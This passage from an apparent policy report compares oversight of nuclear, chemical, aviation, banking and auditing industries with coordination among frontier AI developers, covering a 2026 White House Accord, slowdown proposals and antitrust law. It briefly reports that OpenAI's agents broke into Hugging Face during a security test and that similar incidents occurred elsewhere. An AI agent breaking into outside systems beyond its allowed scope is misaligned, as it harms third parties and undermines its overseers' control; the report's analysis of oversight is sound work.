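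The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO with the power to close a plant. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant had not improved enough. After the shutdown, INPO wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

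People disagree about which part of this arrangement matters most. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the chief executives' involvement and tough, private peer reviews, and plays down federal authority and penalties. But penalties could still have mattered, because the threat of them can work even when no one imposes them. INPO's effect is also hard to measure, because every American nuclear plant belonged to it and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time.

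### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. In 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt them.

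The codes told companies what kinds of programme to run, but not how much pollution to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already warned of a collective action problem, in which each member could leave the effort to others.

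King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the programme at 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the norm for facilities of that size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than other firms and improved no faster than them after the programme began. By some measures, members improved more slowly, although the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half.

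The finding is limited because members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier, and because the study did not cover accidents. Still, the study gives no sign that the programme worked. King and Lenox think some companies joined for the good reputation and then did little to earn it. The association later replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the research helped bring about reform.

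Responsible Care also relied on chief executives' signatures and on embarrassing poor performers at meetings, so these methods cannot be enough by themselves. INPO had its own inspectors, a link to insurance and a regulator that could close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They also point out that INPO's members hardly competed, because most had local monopolies at regulated prices. A company could help another company's plant without losing customers to it, which AI developers cannot count on.

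INPO had fewer members than the chemical association, which had about 180, but a small membership does not explain INPO's success. It began with around 50 companies. Thirty years later it still covered 26, running 104 reactors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Even 26 is several times the number of frontier AI developers.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

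Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and Airbus is its only big competitor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify each design as safe, was well placed to know Boeing well. But it delegated much of the work to selected Boeing employees, who checked designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's staff.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, killing another 157.

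The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes information that Boeing withheld. Boeing did not tell pilots that the flight-control software MCAS existed. It kept delivering aircraft after learning that a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of them. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the delay "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, but the rules did not require Boeing to share the test result.

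Delegation made it easier for safety concerns to stay inside the company. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, the two problems that later brought down both aircraft, but the concerns never reached the FAA. FAA officials also described cases in which their managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's experts. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of those who replied said the agency delegated too much to industry.

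Democratic staff wrote the committee's account, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. Stephen Dickson, who then ran the FAA, said the system was not broken but could improve, Good Morning America reported. But if the certification did follow the rules, the rules were too weak.

Having only one rival did not make Boeing cautious, either. The committee blames much of what went wrong on pressure to save money and stay on schedule in order to compete with Airbus's A320neo.

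| Date | What happened to Boeing |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The FAA grounded the 737 MAX, after China and Europe had done so; it stayed grounded for 20 months |
| January 2021 | Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, and prosecutors put a fraud charge on hold |
| January 2024 | A panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 a month |
| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December |
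| May 2025 | Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending |
| September 2025 | The FAA let Boeing certify some of its own finished aircraft again |
| November 2025 | The judge dismissed the case, saying he disagreed with the decision but could not block it |

Boeing therefore entered 2026 without a conviction over the crashes. Only $244 million of the 2021 settlement was a criminal fine, about 0.25% of Boeing's 2018 revenue. Most of the rest went to airlines.

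The duopoly probably limited what the authorities could do. Airbus had sold its competing aircraft years ahead, so airlines could not easily switch. A conviction might also have barred Boeing, one of America's largest military suppliers, from government contracts. But prosecutors did not give the duopoly as their reason, and the case was hard to prove. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors put on trial.

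The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, but it came only after two crashes. The later limit on production may be a better model, because it hurt Boeing's profits without taking aircraft away from airlines that already had them.

### Too large to fail, or to prosecute

Bank regulators have the same difficulty. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided a conviction. A few months later Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because a criminal charge might damage the economy.

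Regulators have often missed problems even at firms they supervise closely. In 2012 the main regulator of America's national banks had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase, but they failed to stop a series of trades in London that lost $6.2 billion.

Rescuing one large firm can make the survivors larger. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up, but they arranged for UBS to buy it instead. Switzerland now has one global bank instead of two, and after the merger that bank's assets were about twice the country's annual output.

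A penalty that destroys one firm can also make it harder to penalize those that remain. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five big accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. By then prosecutors were investigating KPMG, one of the remaining four, for selling fraudulent tax shelters. They let KPMG pay $456 million instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought prosecutors feared that a conviction would leave only three big accounting firms.

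AI could go the same way. A government that wanted to suspend OpenAI or Anthropic would have to consider how that would affect the firm's users, the cloud companies that depend on its contracts, and those companies' lenders.

### When inspectors compete for clients

If a firm can choose its inspector, it may choose a lenient one. Competition among inspectors therefore raises a different problem from competition among the firms they inspect.

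*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price, but a driver whose car passed was more likely to come back for repairs. For each extra competitor within about two city blocks, a station passed roughly one more car out of every 100 that should have failed.

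The details suggest cheating. The effect showed up in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to rig, and hardly at all in newer ones. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when they had competitors nearby. An extra competitor raised pass rates about four times as much at new stations as at established ones.

When prices are fixed, competition between hospitals can help patients, because patients and the government both want better treatment. But when testing stations compete on service, their results become less honest, because the customer wants a pass even if the public wants the truth.

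Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict because the borrowers pay them. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth from a small agency into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. In one test, where Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe. That ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch's share was high.

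This result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Later research supports the original finding, as Standard & Poor's gave Japanese firms higher ratings after American regulators recognised a local rival (HKUST, 2023). The emissions study is stronger evidence because it compared stations that needed customers with stations that did not.

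### Who should pay an AI auditor?

Several AI developers promised in 2026 to hire outside auditors. If each developer chooses and pays its own, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the testing stations.

An experiment in India suggests a remedy. In the state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Some audits cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that the auditors were not taking all of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories:

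- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover honest work.
- A separate team repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched that team's.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking better people. The factories then polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell which change mattered most.

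Copying this in AI would be harder because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a second team measuring the same chimney can expect a similar number. The developer also controls what an auditor sees and may control what the auditor can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

Auditors depend more on each client when there are fewer developers. If 50 developers divide their work equally among ten audit firms, each firm has five clients and loses a fifth of its income when one leaves. With five developers, half of the firms have no client and the other half have one each, so a firm that offends its client could lose all its income. A single audit firm would not face that pressure, but it could become as hard to punish as KPMG. It seems better to have several audit firms and let someone other than the developer choose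 among them.

### When small numbers help

A small number of firms makes oversight easier under three conditions:

1. The overseer has expertise of its own. It must be able to find a problem that the company has not pointed out, with staff whose pay and careers don't depend on that company. A second overseer helps. After the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's aviation regulator carried out its own review of the aircraft instead of relying on the FAA's.
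2. It has penalties that it would actually use. A small fine changes little, and a threat to close a vital company is hard to believe. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Delaying a developer's next model, or restricting a dangerous use of the current one, might cost it more while leaving most customers with a service.
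3. Customers have somewhere else to go. This should be easier in AI than in aviation, because many customers can switch models quickly, but the other developers would need enough chips. If a regulator suspended one of five equal developers, the other four would each have to serve 25 percent more. If it suspended one of two, the other would have to double its capacity.

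## Have AI developers found it easier to coordinate because they are few?

Frontier developers have agreed to warn one another about threats, set up safety teams and hire auditors. They have not agreed to slow down, although several of their leaders said in September 2026 that the industry should. Their small number has probably helped two or three companies work together closely, but it does not explain the wider promises, because larger groups had already made similar ones.

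### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing risks, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses (such as a new way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), attempts to misuse models, and new abilities that could be dangerous. As the Forum described it, the agreement does not require a member that receives a warning to delay a release. This makes the agreement easy to keep, because members give up little by sending a warning. Neither xAI nor the Chinese developers were members at the time.

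OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But they tested only models that were already on sale. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract scrutiny from competition regulators.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four parts:

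- Each company should have internal controls that track dangerous abilities, test whether its models meet safety requirements and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team should run those controls.
- An outside auditor should check that they work.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

Several of the companies' practices already matched parts of this list. The Accord is one page long and sets no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding".

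The companies added dates to their promises on 3 December. Each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

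All six signatories are American. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but did not sign. Six companies clearly had a frontier model in early December. Two of them, Amazon and Moonshot, are outside the Accord, and both publish their models' weights. An auditor could test an open-weight model before release, but the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards or stop users from removing its safeguards.

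Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are also outside the Accord. All three were among 17 Chinese companies that made general safety commitments through a Chinese industry body in December 2024. But no agreement commits American and Chinese developers to slow down together.

### Calls for a slowdown

The Accord followed months of discussion about a much more ambitious idea, a coordinated slowdown in AI development. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

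The leaders of three AI developers favored different kinds of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States.

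In the second week of September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He said some conversations between competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

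Altman said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he did not think OpenAI needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working together weeks earlier.

The government was less enthusiastic. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson later attended the meeting that set the Accord's dates.

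On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. It also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. It does not allege that the companies' safety worries are fake.

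Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released new, cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) notes that these were not big advances in capability, and Anthropic said it had tested its model more rigorously than any before. Neither company had promised to hold anything back, but the releases will make it harder for the subscribers to show they are getting less for their money.

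### What the law allows

The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint promise to stop developing or releasing models looks a lot like a restriction on output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

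Good intentions may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was unsafe.

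AI developers might distinguish their case by pausing only when a model fails a particular test, whereas the engineers' ban covered every job. They might also argue that common tests aid competition by helping customers compare products. But in 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers over an alleged agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI developers would be delaying technology that might harm the public rather than protect it, but they would still be agreeing not to compete on new technology, as the carmakers were accused of doing.

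The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange a pause. The table adapts Felstead's discussion of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which dangerous test results trigger a pause.

| Who decides on the pause? | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Uncertain, because the contracts may work like one agreement | Everyone must trust the auditor |
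| The developers, by a joint agreement | High | Clear terms and penalties make it work, but also help to prove a conspiracy |
| The government, by law | Very low | Congress must pass the law |

A company may lawfully copy a competitor's decision. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an agreement, because competitors can act alike for their own reasons. OpenAI might therefore have acted lawfully when it followed Anthropic in bringing in evaluators, though the subscribers see the public exchange between the companies as more than imitation.

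The law also allows competitors to lobby together. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways could campaign jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. But in 1990 it ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Developers can therefore ask Congress together for a speed limit on AI development, but they would take a legal risk by agreeing to follow one until Congress acts.

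Courts usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards if the process is fair. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The Court held that antitrust law's exemption for lobbying did not protect them. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to write safety standards. If those standards required developers to be able to withdraw a model, no open-weight developer could comply, and Amazon or Moonshot might complain that its competitors had written the rules to exclude it.

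White House approval would not make a private agreement legal. When oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their price-support scheme, the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that only Congress could grant immunity. Congress has sometimes done so, as in the Defense Production Act, which created an antitrust defence for some agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

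### Exemption or guidance?

Developers could do a good deal of joint work on safety without an antitrust exemption. A federal law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can protect participants from triple damages, but it does not cover agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

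The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had already asked for such guidance.

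The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could specify which kinds of joint testing by developers the agencies will not challenge. But they would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing, so they would probably help shared testing more than a joint pause.

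Opponents of an exemption doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

### Why fewer companies look more like a cartel

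A promise would be easier to keep among fewer developers, but their customers would have fewer alternatives. If two of 20 equal companies agree to delay their next models, customers can still choose from the other 18, but if only two companies exist, the same agreement covers the whole market.

A slowdown could also be very profitable. The hypothetical developer spends $4 billion on training a model and $3 per million tokens on serving it. If all developers agreed to replace their models half as often, it might sell two quadrillion tokens from each model instead of one, and its training cost would fall from $4 per million tokens to $2. At a price of $10 per million tokens, its margin after serving and training would rise from $3 to $5, while customers would wait twice as long for a better model. Developers might want this even if they had no safety worries. A slowdown would particularly help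 independent developers.

Competitors outside the agreement would limit these profits, but they would also undermine its safety benefits. Moonshot was 93 days behind the leader in early December. If the leaders halved their speed and Moonshot continued at the leaders' old speed, it would catch up in about six months. It might take longer if Moonshot depends on copying the leaders' work. The leaders would therefore want Moonshot in the agreement, but its customers would then lose one of their main alternatives.

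A pause is easier to tell from a cartel if it applies only to models that fail a published test and an independent body decides when it ends. The companies would also have to stay free to compete on price, and the independent body would need enforcement power. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that inspectors embedded in banks are effective only because the government can punish the banks, and that Amodei's evaluators would lack that backing.

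### What brought the companies together?

If small numbers were the main reason for agreement, larger groups should have struggled to make similar promises. They did not.

| Date | Companies | What they promised or did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | 16 | Promised the White House to test models before release and share information about risks |
| May 2024 | 16 at first | Promised at a summit in Seoul to set danger limits and not to build or release models that would exceed them |
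| March 2025 | 6 | Agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share warnings |
| Summer 2025 | 2 | Tested each other's models |
| September 2026 | 6 | Signed the White House Accord |

Fifteen companies had made the first set of promises by the end of 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The Seoul promise was worded more strongly than the Accord. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the companies that made it. All these public promises were voluntary, and a company can sign one without knowing whether its competitors will keep it.

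The timing also suggests that having few developers did not make coordination easier. In March 2023, when perhaps three companies were at the frontier, an open letter asked developers to pause for six months, and none did. By September 2026 there were more frontier developers, but several of their leaders were calling for a slowdown. Amodei's explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much during a pause.

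Shared incidents probably did most to change the leaders' minds. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so no company could treat the problem as OpenAI's alone. America's nuclear operators set up their own inspectors after Three Mile Island for much the same reason. But the attack was not the only cause, because Anthropic had already raised a joint pause in June.

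The White House did more than anyone else to get this concern into a signed document, and the companies set dates only after meeting its task force. But it pushed them to police themselves rather than to slow down, and it opposed the exemption they might need to slow down together.

Having few developers did make coordination quicker. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the Accord after a conversation at a state dinner, sent round a draft and had six signatures the following week. The closest cooperation has also involved the fewest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and only three companies took part in the private talks before the lawsuit. This fits the theory that small groups cooperate more easily, although these companies may simply have been the most willing.

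No group of frontier developers, large or small, has yet jointly held back a product its members could have sold. The Accord could lead to a first test in 2027, if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model ready for release and the developer has to decide whether to delay it while its competitors carry on.
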